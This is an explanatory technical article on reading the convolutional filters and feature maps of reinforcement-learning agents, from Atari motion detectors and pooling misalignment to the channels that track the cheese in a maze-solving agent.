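Each first-layer filter in an Atari agent has a separate 8×8 block of weights for each of the four stacked frames and adds the four results. According to *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects* (2019), stacking recent frames is the most standard way to provide motion information, and it relies on the assumption that the network will extract the motion if necessary.

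A single filter can do this. In the example below, the image is a strip of four pixels and each row is one frame, with the oldest at the top.

```
           weights         ball moving left   ball moving right
frame 1    -1 -1 -1  3         0 0 0 1             1 0 0 0
frame 2    -1 -1  3 -1         0 0 1 0             0 1 0 0
frame 3    -1  3 -1 -1         0 1 0 0             0 0 1 0
frame 4     3 -1 -1 -1         1 0 0 0             0 0 0 1
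total                            12                  -4
```

A ball moving left meets a weight of 3 in every frame, for a total of 12. A ball moving right meets only negative weights, and the ReLU turns its total of −4 into zero. A stationary ball also gives zero, because it meets one weight of 3 and three of −1. A ball moving left at two pixels per frame is on the strip for only two frames, and its total is 2. The filter therefore responds most strongly to a ball moving left at one pixel per frame.

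If the negative weights were all zero, a stationary bright line across the whole strip would give 12, the same as the ball moving left. With the actual weights, the line gives zero.

This filter also responds to sudden changes. An object that appears at the leftmost pixel in the last frame gives a total of 3 even though it hasn't moved. In a Seaquest agent, Such and colleagues found a first-layer filter that detected blinking objects, which it could do only because it received more than one frame.

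The feature map of a motion filter shows a bright spot but not the direction of movement. To find the direction, Dammann looked at the weights of a Breakout filter. The strongest weights were at the top right in the first block and shifted towards the bottom left over the four blocks, so Dammann concluded that the filter detects objects moving down and to the left. Feeding the network the same four frames in reverse order would test this. The spot should fade if the filter depends on the direction of motion, but not if it responds to any small bright object.

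In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) used controlled images to measure responses to motion. Their agents watched seven dots in a 55×55-pixel image and had to decide whether the motion was to the left or right. In each frame, each dot either continued in the common direction or reappeared at a random place. The researchers varied the strength of the motion by setting the probability that a dot continued between 0 and 100%.

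About 75% of the convolutional units examined had activations that consistently rose or fell with the direction and strength of the motion. These units come before the network's memory, so they must detect motion from the four stacked input frames. They also come after a pooling step, so this is not strictly a finding about the first layer. The percentage is probably high because the task involves little besides motion, and it may well be lower in a game like Breakout. The method would still work there if one changed only the ball's speed or direction and plotted the activation.

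### A Breakout agent during training

Dammann's 2021 student project shows the maps and weights of two of the 32 first-layer filters in a Breakout agent after 10,000, 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 3 million training steps. One filter was already picking out horizontal lines, such as the paddle and the edges of the bricks, at 500,000 steps. The other, which detects objects moving down and to the left, took until 1.5 million. Before that, its map also contained artefacts such as a line at the top of the screen, as one would expect from a motion filter whose weights do not yet cancel out for stationary objects.

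Dammann suggests that the agent learned to detect the ball later than the lines because the ball is much smaller. The agent may also have had fewer examples to learn from, since the lines are always on the screen but the ball moves down and to the left only some of the time. The timing is rough, because the first filter could have settled at any point between 10,000 and 500,000 steps, and the second between 1 million and 1.5 million. With two filters from one training run, it is hard to say whether agents generally learn lines before motion.

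In the pictures, the filters hardly seem to change after the first 0.5 to 1.5 million steps. To check this, Dammann compared every weight with its value 10,000 steps earlier and averaged the absolute differences for each layer. This average stayed constant throughout training. Dammann's explanation is that a filter can become stronger without changing its pattern, as its high weights rise and its low weights fall. If every weight doubles, a picture scaled to the filter's own range looks the same, although the filter's weighted sums are twice as large.

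The weights may also have been moving back and forth around a fixed pattern. A weight that rises by 0.01 and then falls by 0.01 counts as much in this average as one that rises by 0.01 twice. Comparing each saved filter with its final version would show whether the filters were still changing in a consistent direction.

Dammann describes an agent trained on BeamRider whose score fell by around 30% in the second half of training. Two of its first-layer filters kept their general shape during the decline, which Dammann took as a hint that the forgetting happened in deeper layers. That may be right, but the Breakout results show that weights can keep changing while the filters look the same. A stronger test would be to copy the first-layer weights from the agent's best period into the later network and see whether the score recovers.

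### Filters from different training algorithms

Such and colleagues compared first-layer filters from agents that had the same convolutional design but were trained with different algorithms. Most of the algorithms use gradients, meaning they calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the training objective and adjust the weights accordingly. Agents trained this way often had filters with spatial structure, which sometimes resembled edge detectors but were never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs. Such and colleagues think this may be because Atari games are visually simpler than natural images.

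Two of the gradient-based algorithms often failed to learn the game Venture, and their filters there looked more random. But structured filters do not seem necessary for playing well, since agents trained by the two evolutionary algorithms had irregular filters even when their scores were competitive with those of the gradient-trained agents.

The difference may come from how the algorithms change the weights. In gradient training, the update to a first-layer weight depends on the pixels that weight multiplies. Neighbouring pixels in a game frame usually have similar values, so neighbouring weights get similar updates and tend to form smooth patches. In evolutionary algorithms, random changes that neither help nor harm the score can remain. If this is correct, smooth filters reflect the training method as well as what the agent has learned.

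Gradient-trained filters commonly had a similar pattern for each of the four frames, with weaker weights for the older ones. In the evolved filters, the weights were not discernibly larger for the newest frame. One of the evolutionary algorithms penalized large weights, so such a penalty alone cannot explain the larger weights for newer frames in the gradient-trained agents.

Such and colleagues ranked 55 games by the strength of deep Q-networks' first-layer weights on the three older frames relative to those on the newest. An earlier study had used information theory to identify eight games, out of 49, in which the agent's actions depend on memory. Six of those eight were among the top twelve in the ranking, compared with about two expected by chance. The first-layer weights alone can therefore give a rough idea of how much an agent relies on past frames.

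Another first-layer filter in the Seaquest agent with the blink detector was always most active at the same place on the edge of the screen. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so the image at that place must match them better than anywhere else. Such and colleagues suggest that later layers could use this fixed point to locate other objects, but they did not test this.

### Measuring the structure of a filter

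*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes power spectral entropy as a measure of filter structure that doesn't depend on visual judgement. Any grid of weights is a sum of striped wave patterns with different widths and directions. A filter with a simple overall pattern needs only a few of these waves, while a random filter needs nearly all of them.

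The calculation starts by subtracting the filter's mean from each weight. For the resulting M×N filter W, a Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave:

Ŵ(u,v) = Σₘ Σₙ W(m,n) · exp[−2πi(um/M + vn/N)]

Here m and n are the row and column of a weight, and u and v are the numbers of cycles the wave completes down and across the filter. The next step turns the squared strengths into shares that add up to 1, and the last computes their entropy:

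p(u,v) = |Ŵ(u,v)|² / Σ |Ŵ|²

power spectral entropy = −Σ p(u,v) · log p(u,v)

The result is zero if one wave accounts for the whole pattern. Its upper bound is log(MN), and filters with random starting weights come close to that bound.

The 2×2 edge filter from the first worked example, with −1 in the left column and +1 in the right, consists of a single wave, so its entropy is zero. A 2×2 filter with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere has equal power in all three available waves. Its entropy is log 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for a 2×2 filter once the mean has been removed. Yet this filter is orderly, since it just copies one pixel. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses patterns concentrated in a small part of the filter. Low entropy is good evidence of structure, but a filter with high entropy may still be orderly.

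They used the measure on agents that had to reach a target with one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco, using a 64×64 colour camera image. For half of the agents, the simulator kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the target. This technique, visual domain randomisation, is meant to prepare agents for the less predictable appearance of the real world. Half of the agents in each group also received readings from the arm's joints. Five training runs for each combination of arm, randomisation and joint readings produced 40 networks, each with two convolutional layers.

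Agents trained with randomised visuals had filters with lower entropy, and so more spatial structure, especially in the first layer. Their second-layer filters also had larger weights. The table gives the differences as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0.251 means that, at some level of entropy, the share of filters below that level differs by 25 percentage points between the two groups.

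| Property of the filters | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Power spectral entropy | 0.251 | 0.044 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.072 | 0.285 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the test treats the filters as independent even though filters in the same network were trained together. The sizes of the differences are therefore more informative than the significance levels.

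Activation maximisation gave similar results. The first-layer images were simpler and more colourful for agents trained without randomisation, and had more contrast and clearer edges for agents trained with it. This makes sense, because an agent can't rely on a table's colour if it keeps changing, but the table's edge stays where it is. One agent also had several first-layer filters that looked dead, although at least one of them affected the agent's performance.

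Agents with less structured filters still did well in the conditions they had trained for. Among the Jaco agents with joint readings, those trained without randomised visuals reached 99.5% of the targets under the simulator's standard visuals, compared with 99.1% for those trained with randomisation. When Dai and colleagues added a red cube to distract the agents from the red target, the agents trained without randomisation reached only 25.8% of the targets, while those trained with it reached 97.0%. Structured filters may partly explain this robustness, but randomisation also affected the rest of the network, so the comparison cannot show how much the filters contributed.

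### Playing with random filters

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) tested whether agents need learned filters. Norton gave the three convolutional layers of the standard Atari network random weights and froze them, so training could change only the later, fully connected layers.

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, three of these agents averaged 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. Three agents with trainable filters and the same training procedure averaged 14.4, 20.5 and 20.6. During training, the probability that the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one rose to 25%. These "sticky actions" make it hard to succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses.

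A good score does not always prove that an agent uses the image. In the game Freeway, constantly pressing "up" earns about 65% of the best possible score. To test this in Pong, Norton set the active units in the agents' first trained layer to zero, which removed almost all information about the screen from the later layers. Every agent's score fell to −21, so the agents depended on the information that passed through the random filters.

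In Breakout without sticky actions, three agents with random filters averaged scores of 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for an agent with learned filters. With sticky actions, random-filter agents trained under those conditions averaged only 49 to 63, compared with 298 for the agent with learned filters. Learned filters therefore seem to matter much more for some tasks than for others. Norton froze all three convolutional layers together, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the first.

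In the Pong agents, training could not create a channel for the ball or the paddle, but two of the three still played at a near-expert level. An agent can therefore play well with first-layer filters that have no recognisable purpose.

### Why frozen Breakout filters failed on BeamRider

Dammann also tried reusing filters learned on Breakout in two other games, BeamRider and Ms Pac-Man, by freezing the trained agent's three convolutional layers and training new later layers. The Ms Pac-Man agent learned to play, though notably worse than a normally trained one, while the BeamRider agent did not seem to learn anything. Agents that started with the Breakout filters and adjusted them during training eventually did as well as normally trained ones.

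The failure on BeamRider was surprising because the game's enemies are about the same size as the ball in Breakout and move in similar ways. To find the cause, Dammann drew all 32 first-layer maps for a BeamRider frame. They mainly highlighted the player and horizontal lines, and none seemed to mark the enemies in front of the player. Dammann concluded that this was probably why the agent failed to learn. A saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image affects the network's output, supported this explanation. It was bright around the player but not at the top of the screen, where enemies appear.

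This explanation is plausible, but Dammann did not test it. Information about the enemies could be spread over several channels, as information about the cheese is in the maze agent. Norton's Pong agents also show that an agent can learn to hit a ball without any filter trained to detect it. The saliency map can't confirm the explanation, because it also depends on the later layers. If those layers had learned nothing about enemies for some other reason, the top of the map would be dark even if the first layer represented the enemies clearly. The second or third convolutional layer could also have lost the information, since both were frozen too.

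Subtracting first-layer maps made without an enemy from those made with one would show whether the layer responds to the enemy. Linear probes trained to predict the enemies' positions from each layer could show where that information becomes hard to recover. Freezing only the first layer and training the rest of the network on BeamRider would also help. If the agent then learned to play, the first-layer filters could not have caused its earlier failure.

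## How pooling and stride shift, blur and hide features

The maze agent's first-layer maps still look like mazes. Trim and Grayston found maps from a convolution in the next IMPALA block, after at least one pooling step, much harder to read. The mouse stood in the top right corner, and several channels were clearly active around it, but their activations peaked just below the corner. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the lower resolution caused this offset but left the question open.

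Low resolution makes a spot bigger and blurrier, but does not by itself move it down. The method used to enlarge the map, the padding at its edges and the learned filters can all move it down.

### Coarse cells with wide receptive fields

A maze square is 64/25 = 2.56 pixels wide. After one pooling step, each cell of a 32×32 map is 2 pixels wide. After two, each cell of a 16×16 map is 4 pixels wide, or about 1.56 squares. A piece of cheese takes up about 41% of the area of one of these larger cells, and a wall and the corridor beside it can easily fall in the same cell.

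In the layer that Mini and colleagues studied, each cell has a receptive field of 45×45 pixels but covers only a 4×4 patch of the observation when the feature map is enlarged to match it. A bright cell over empty floor may therefore be a response to a junction several squares away.

The network can retain an object's exact position even when each map is coarse. This layer has 32,768 activations, more than the 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers in the observation. If one channel responds to cheese in the left half of a cell and another to cheese in the right half, later layers can compute the position from both channels, even though each map shows the same square blob. Trim and Grayston saw no map at their chosen depth that singled out the cheese, and suggested resolution as one possible reason. Resolution seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Mini and colleagues saw the cheese in channels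 with only 16×16 cells.

### Where each cell belongs

If the pixels in a row are numbered from 0 to 63 and the pooling window is three pixels wide, with a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding on each side, the window for cell 0 covers the padding, pixel 0 and pixel 1. The window for cell i covers pixels 2i − 1, 2i and 2i + 1, so its centre is pixel 2i. Plain enlargement draws the cell over pixels 2i and 2i + 1, with its centre at 2i + 0.5. The enlarged map is therefore half a pixel too far to the right and, by the same reasoning, half a pixel too low.

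A second pooling step centres cell i on cell 2i of the previous map, which is centred on pixel 4i. The 3×3 convolutions in between don't move the centres, because they have one cell of padding on each side. Enlarging the map draws cell i over pixels 4i to 4i + 3, centred on 4i + 1.5. Every cell of the 16×16 map is therefore the right size in the enlarged picture but 1.5 pixels too far down and to the right, or about 0.6 of a maze square.

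Other kinds of pooling give different errors. These are the results after two pooling steps on a 64-pixel image:

| Pooling window and padding | True centre of cell i | Centre when enlarged | Error in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, one cell on each side | 4i | 4i + 1.5 | 1.5 pixels right and down |
| 3×3, one cell at the right and bottom only | 4i + 3 | 4i + 1.5 | 1.5 pixels left and up |
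| 3×3, none | 4i + 3 | 4.27i + 1.63 | from 1.4 pixels left and up to 2.4 right and down |
| 2×2, none | 4i + 1.5 | 4i + 1.5 | none |

The stride is 2 in every row. The second row shows how TensorFlow's "same" setting behaves when the map has an even width, so moving a network from one software library to another can reverse the direction of the error. In the third row, the map has only 15 cells, and stretching them over 64 pixels makes the error vary with position.

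The maze agent almost certainly belongs in the first row, because its maps shrink from 64 to 32 to 16 cells, whereas pooling without padding would give 31 and 15. The networks are written in PyTorch, whose documented size formula counts the padding twice, once for each side. duo_ai, a package with a PyTorch version of the IMPALA block, sets the pooling window to 3, the stride to 2 and the padding to 1. It also creates a new pooling step every time the network runs. The documentation of *procgen-tools*, the shard theory team's software behind Mini and colleagues' study, says the maze networks did the same with steps that have no learned weights, such as ReLUs. These steps did not exist between runs, so hooks could not be attached to them. The team rewrote the models to give every step a permanent name.

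An error of 1.5 pixels matters when someone converts cells to maze squares. Mini and colleagues used a linear mapping from the 16×16 map to the 25×25 grid to mark where they had edited an activation. If such a mapping simply scales the map up to the grid, it puts cell 8 in square 13, counting from 0, although the cell's centre is in square 12. Along each axis, 9 of the 16 cells end up one square off. This hardly affects a claim that the mouse heads for a region of the maze, but it could put a marker inside a wall.

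### What could have moved the mouse's peak

The enlargement error is in the right direction to explain Trim and Grayston's observation, but it is probably too small. It also shifts where cells appear in the picture without changing which cell is brightest, and Trim and Grayston describe the peak as missing the top right pixel.

Suppose that the maze fills the whole grid, so that the centre of the mouse is at about pixel row 0.8, and that the brightest cell is in the second row of the map. The table shows how far below the mouse the peak would then appear. It covers both map sizes because Trim and Grayston do not specify which convolution in the block they used.

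| Map | True centre of the second row | Centre when enlarged | Apparent distance below the mouse | Part due to enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 16×16 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.7 pixels | 1.5 pixels |

Enlargement accounts for about 30% of the distance in both maps. In the 32×32 map, the remaining 1.2 pixels are less than half a maze square, so there may be little left to explain, but in the 16×16 map the remaining 3.2 pixels are more than a square.

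Learned filters could easily account for the rest. A 3×3 filter whose only large weight is in the middle of its top row copies its input one row lower. That one-row shift equals 2 image pixels after one pooling step and 4 after two. Later layers can learn to allow for the shift, so there is no particular reason for training to remove it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found such shifts of up to a few squares in the channels of a Sokoban agent, even though its maps keep one cell for every square of the game. To measure the shifts, they described each level with simple maps, such as the positions of the boxes and the directions in which the boxes would later move. They shifted these maps by −2 to 2 squares along each axis, used linear regression to predict a channel's activations from each of the 25 versions, and kept the shift with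 the smallest error. They checked the result by eye for all 96 channels and corrected the offsets before drawing any maps. The agent's first two convolutions have 4×4 filters, which have no middle cell, and this may contribute to the shift. It cannot be the whole cause, because the offsets differ between channels.

Padding at the corner could also move the peak, but it does not explain a purely downward shift. A 3×3 filter centred on the corner cell covers four real cells and five cells of padding, while one centred a row lower covers six real cells. A channel that adds up evidence from around the mouse may therefore peak slightly inside the map, but this effect pushes the peak left as much as down. Swapped rows and columns do not explain the shift either, since the spot would then have been near the bottom left.

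Moving the mouse to many squares would help distinguish these explanations. If the peak is always one cell below the mouse after correcting for enlargement, the filters cause the offset. If the offset disappears away from the border, padding is the more likely cause.

### Max, mean and L2 pooling

Pooling also changes how bright things look. The table compares max and mean pooling with L2 pooling, the smoother kind in the CoinRun agent, which takes the square root of the sum of the squares. (Some versions of L2 pooling average the squares instead, which halves the results below.) For a 2×2 window:

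| Values in the window | Max | Mean | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 4 | 11.3 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| −8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −2 | 8 |

Max pooling preserves the peak activation of a small spot but hides how much of the window the spot filled. Mean pooling makes the spot four times as faint, so a response to something as small as the cheese can become hard to distinguish from the background. L2 pooling reflects both strength and extent, but it can give the same result for one strong activation and four moderate ones.

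The last row matters for the maze agent because its first pooling step comes before any ReLU. Under max pooling, a strong negative activation is lost if any other value in the window is higher. L2 pooling preserves the activation's magnitude but not its sign. This makes no difference in the CoinRun agent if the ReLU has already removed the negative values.

Max pooling also treats bright and dark detail differently. The strips below show a corridor two pixels wide between two walls. One channel is bright on walls and the other is bright on floor. The pooling window is three pixels wide, with a stride of two.

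```
                 bright on walls     bright on floor
before pooling   1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1     0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0
after pooling     1   1   1   1       0   1   1   0
```

In the first channel the corridor has disappeared, because every window includes some wall. In the second it has doubled in width, from two pixels to two cells of two pixels each. Real corridors in a full-size maze are 2.56 pixels wide, so only some survive in maps like the first, depending on how they line up with the windows. A blocked corridor in a wall map is therefore no evidence that the agent treats the corridor as blocked, since the information may be intact in a different channel.

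### One-pixel moves and false patterns

A stride above one makes a map depend on exactly where an object falls relative to the sampling positions. In the first worked example, a stride of 2 made the 2×2 edge filter miss the vertical bar completely. Moving the bar one pixel to the left brings the response back:

```
                    image       stride-2 map after ReLU
original bar        0 0 1 0          0 0
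                    0 0 1 0          0 0
                    0 0 1 0
                    0 0 0 0

bar one pixel left  0 1 0 0          2 0
                    0 1 0 0          1 0
                    0 1 0 0
                    0 0 0 0
```

A reader who saw only the first frame would conclude that the filter ignores the bar. In an animation, the response would flicker as the bar moved steadily across the screen. Other filters in the same layer may respond at the positions this one misses, so flicker in one map does not mean that the agent repeatedly fails to detect the object.

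Widely spaced samples can also create patterns that are not in the image, an effect called aliasing. In a stretch of maze where wall and corridor alternate square by square, the pattern repeats every 5.12 pixels. Reading one value every 4 pixels gives this sequence:

wall, floor, floor, wall, wall, floor, floor, wall, wall, wall

The samples show bands two or three cells wide that repeat about every 18 pixels, or seven squares. A reader might mistake them for thick walls or large rooms. Pooling and convolution partly average neighbouring pixels, which weakens such bands but does not always remove them. Shifting the whole observation by one pixel is a quick test, because false bands move by much more than a pixel or change shape.

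### Checkerboards and borders

When the pooling window is larger than the stride, neighbouring windows overlap and some pixels belong to more windows than others. For 3×3 windows with a stride of 2 and one cell of padding, these are the numbers of windows that contain each pixel in the top left corner of the map:

```
1 2 1 2
2 4 2 4
1 2 1 2
2 4 2 4
```

When pooling windows overlap, a single bright pixel can light up one, two or four cells after max pooling, depending on its position. This unevenness also affects any method that works backwards from an output to the pixels, such as many saliency maps and activation maximisation. Pixels in four windows can receive four contributions, so the resulting image may show a regular grid or checkerboard unrelated to the game.

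The designers of the CoinRun agent avoided this gridding by making the pooling window the same size as the stride, 2×2, so that each pixel belongs to exactly one window. This also keeps an enlarged map aligned with the screen, as the earlier table shows. They chose L2 pooling to make the gradients more continuous. With max pooling, only the highest value in a window affects the output, so a tiny change in the values can switch all the influence from one pixel to another. With L2 pooling, every non-zero value has influence in proportion to its size. The designers thought that reducing the number of convolutional layers had done the most to make the agent readable.

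Borders also cause artefacts. Convolutions usually pad the image with zeros, so a filter that detects a change from dark to bright may respond all along the edge of the screen. The effect spreads further inwards in deeper layers. In the maze agent's 16×16 layer, a receptive field reaches 22 pixels in each direction from its centre, so only 25 of the 256 cells have a field entirely within the image. Padding probably affects most of the others only weakly, but a bright frame around a map, or a bright corner that stays in place from maze to maze, is more likely to come from padding than from the game.

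An agent can also use the border. The researchers labelled 16 patterns of activation across channels in the CoinRun agent's third convolution by looking at the parts of the screen that activated each one most. Three of the labels mention an edge of the screen. One refers only to the top or right edge, while the other two list an edge as one of two possible interpretations.

### An extractor without overlapping windows

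The misalignment is much worse in the standard Atari network, which has no padding. Its last convolution has seven cells per row, centred 8 pixels apart from pixel 17.5 to pixel 65.5. Plain enlargement spreads them over all 84 pixels, so the middle cell is in the right place, but the outermost cells appear 12 pixels too close to the edges of the screen.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, give a formula for this displacement. For cell m of a map from an image W pixels wide, with a window of width L and a stride of S, a pixel at distance l from the left of the window is displaced by

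D = mS(1 − 1/r) + l(1 − S/(Lr)), where r = 1 + (S − L)/W

A positive D means the pixel is further right than it appears in the picture. For the whole receptive field of the last Atari convolution, L = 36, S = 8 and W = 84, so r = 2/3. At the middle of the window, where l = 18, the displacement is 12 − 4m pixels, which agrees with the figures above. If S equals L, r = 1 and the displacement is zero everywhere.

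Pham and Cangelosi also describe a "one-to-many problem", in which an object located where several windows overlap can activate several cells. To solve it, they begin the network with convolutions that do not overlap. In the version they tested most widely, an 84×84 input passes through a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 3 and then a 2×2 convolution with a stride of 2. Each cell of the resulting 14×14 map depends only on its own block of 6×6 pixels. A small network then assigns each cell an attention weight and multiplies the cell's activations by it. The weights add up to 1. Ordinary overlapping convolutions follow, to help the agent learn. The human reader looks at the map of attention weights.

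The agents trained on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames. Scores are human-normalised, so 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. The paper labels the higher column the median and the lower one the mean, but these labels are probably swapped, because a few very high scores usually pull the mean on Atari far above the median.

| Network | Column labelled "median" | Column labelled "mean" |
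|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 922% | 140% |
| Overlapping convolutions with attention | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping convolutions only | 896% | 134% |
| Non-overlapping, then overlapping | 944% | 157% |

Using only non-overlapping convolutions lowered both averages, and adding the overlapping layers offset the drop. The full design scores higher than the overlapping network with attention on one average and lower on the other, so alignment seems to reduce performance only slightly, if at all. These averages do not show whether such small gaps exceed the normal variation between training runs.

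Pham and Cangelosi attribute the non-overlapping network's lower scores to a loss of parameter sharing. That explanation is doubtful, because a non-overlapping convolution still uses the same weights at every position. Without overlap, however, an object that straddles two blocks is split between them, and no window covers all of it. Moving the object one pixel can then change the activations a lot. The design fixes the position of each cell but does not reduce aliasing.

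In Pong and Enduro, the attention maps from the new design were sharp and followed the ball or the cars, while those from the overlapping version were blurred and showed several spots for one object. Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye, noting that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists. In games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, some agents got stuck doing nothing, which left the screen static and the attention maps blurred, so these games needed several training runs.

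Their own formula gives the correction for the centre of each cell, so they overstate the problem when they call displacement unavoidable with overlapping windows. Anyone can apply this correction to an existing agent, whereas the new extractor requires training a new one. The correction cannot undo the spread across several cells or remove shifts that come from the filters. In an older attention-based agent playing Space Invaders, Pham and Cangelosi found that one attention map was displaced towards the top left of the enemies and another towards the bottom left. Both maps have the same geometry, so the difference must have been learned.

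### Averaging a whole map

Some newer agents are designed to discard position by pooling. The IMPALA network usually flattens its last maps into one long list of numbers. *Impoola* (2025) instead replaces each map with its average, a step called global average pooling. With 32 maps of 8×8 cells, the later layers would receive 32 numbers instead of 2,048. The change improved performance on Procgen, particularly on new levels, and the modified network outperformed larger and more complex ones. The gains were greatest in games where the view does not stay centred on the player. *Impoola* suggests that the network may do better because it is less sensitive to where things appear on the screen.

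When an agent averages each of its last maps into one number, a map with one cell at 6.4 and 63 cells at zero gives the later layers the same value as a map with every cell at 0.1. The first map looks like a precise detector and the second looks blank. Information about position can reach those layers only through which channels are active and how strongly, so the total brightness of a map matters more than the location of its spots. Earlier maps in the same network can still be read for position.

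### Overlaying a map on the observation

A correct overlay needs the true centre of each cell, which follows from the kernel size k, padding p and stride of every layer up to the recording point. The step between cells grows as in the receptive-field calculation. The offset begins at 0 and changes with each convolution or pooling layer:

new offset = old offset + ((k − 1)/2 − p) × current step

Here p is the padding on the left or top, and the current step is the one before the layer. The centre of cell i is then at pixel (offset + i × step). The centres are at 4i for the maze agent's 16×16 maps, 8i + 17.5 for the last convolution of the Atari network, and 2i + 0.5 for the third convolution of the CoinRun agent, if the CoinRun agent's convolutions have equal padding on both sides.

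1. Use the observation that the network received, after any shrinking or cropping. If the agent receives several frames at once, compare the map with all of them. In Pham and Cangelosi's pictures, a moving object left a trail of attention because it was in a different place in each of the four frames.
2. Draw each cell as a square one step wide around its true centre, without smoothing. The maze agent's 16×16 map should run from −2 to 62 on an axis where pixel 0 is centred at 0. If the observation is enlarged eight times, to 512×512, this means moving the plain enlargement 12 screen pixels up and 12 to the left.
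3. Outline the receptive field of the brightest cell, so that the small square does not look like the only region that matters.
4. Move one object through many positions, including some near the border, and plot the location of the peak against the location of the object. A constant gap that remains is a learned offset for that channel. Either correct it, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, or state it in the caption.
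5. Shift the observation by one pixel at a time, up to the width of one step, and redraw the map. Details that appear and disappear during these shifts depend on the sampling grid, and are a poor basis for deciding what the channel detects.

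## What deeper maps show in maze and platform-game agents

The maze network has 128 maps at its halfway point, each with 16×16 cells. Many are hard to read, but a few are simpler than anything in the first layer, because their positive activations form a spot at the cheese, wherever it is in the maze.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To narrow down the 128 channels, Mini and colleagues first ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference showed which channels the cheese affected. They also built a maze editor linked to a display that redrew the activations after every change. A team member then looked through the affected channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere.

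When the cheese moves to the left in an otherwise unchanged maze, the positive activations in channel 55 move to the left too. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 that visibly tracked it: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Their paper shows the positive values of channel 55 in red, but their earlier online account shows them in blue and the negative values in red, so anyone comparing the two needs to check the colour bar.

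The negative part of the map has no obvious pattern. The team suspected it was mostly noise, and their later experiments gave this some support. A plot of the map after a ReLU would leave out the negative values and show only the patch at the cheese.

The 11 channels have similar-looking maps, but they are not necessarily copies of one another. The team found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

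### Why moving one object makes the search easier

A bright cell at the cheese in a single picture may be a coincidence. If a channel has nothing to do with cheese and its brightest cell is equally likely to be any of the 256, that cell has a 9/256 chance (about 3.5%) of being at the cheese or in one of the eight cells around it. Among 128 such channels, there would be four or five false matches on average.

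Moving the cheese to a distant square of the same maze rules out nearly all the channels that only appear to track it, because a channel that responds only to walls keeps its bright cell in the same place. Switching to a different maze is less effective, because a channel that responds to dead ends would still look like a cheese channel if the cheese happened to be in a dead end in both mazes.

The network's layout also helps, because each pixel of the image can affect only part of each map in this layer. A pixel in the top left corner can affect only a 6×6 block, or 36 of the map's 256 cells, and a pixel in the middle can affect an 11×11 block. If the cheese moves from one corner to the opposite one, the map can change only around the old and new positions. The rest stays the same, so the viewer doesn't need to understand it.

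This search is good at finding channels with a compact spot at the object, but it may miss channels that represent the cheese by a change near the mouse or a faint change over a wide area. Artificial test images may cause it to miss others. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of simulated navigators, found that controlling what the agent sees can weaken some representations and might hide others completely. Recordings from ordinary play are therefore a useful second source.

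Moving the cheese moves all its properties together, so the test can't show which of them the channel detects. In the network's small input image, the cheese is a patch of yellow, and channel 55 might respond to any yellow patch of that size. This is plausible because another maze agent, which Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. Recolouring the cheese, or adding a yellow object of a different shape, would help show what the cheese channels detect.

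### The cheese and the top right corner

The agent's training makes some of its maps ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks that differed in where the cheese could appear. For network n, the cheese was on a random free square in the n×n area at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5, which was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps.

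In a full-size maze, five squares are 12.8 pixels wide, or about three cells of a 16×16 map, so the cheese, the corner and the end of the route to the corner fall within the same small part of the map. A channel that is bright there in every training maze could be responding to any of them. Moving the cheese to the bottom right would distinguish a cheese channel, whose spot would move with it, from a corner channel, whose spot would stay at the top right.

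Channel 55 passes this test, yet the agent that contains it often ignores the cheese and heads for the top right, a case of goal misgeneralisation. In one maze, the agent came within three squares of the cheese and then went to the corner.

Mini and colleagues tested whether features of the maze could predict this choice. They examined 5,239 runs in mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, excluding mazes with cheese in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

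The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls and the network receives the whole maze at once. Mini and colleagues interpret it as evidence that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. A clear spot in channel 55 indicates where the cheese is, but whether the mouse will go there depends on the rest of the maze.

A reader of the online account asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. On this view, the motivation is whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target that normally coincides with the cheese. The disagreement is partly about words, but the reader's more cautious description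 fits the maps better because they show a location. Experiments on the network are needed to find out how that location affects the mouse.

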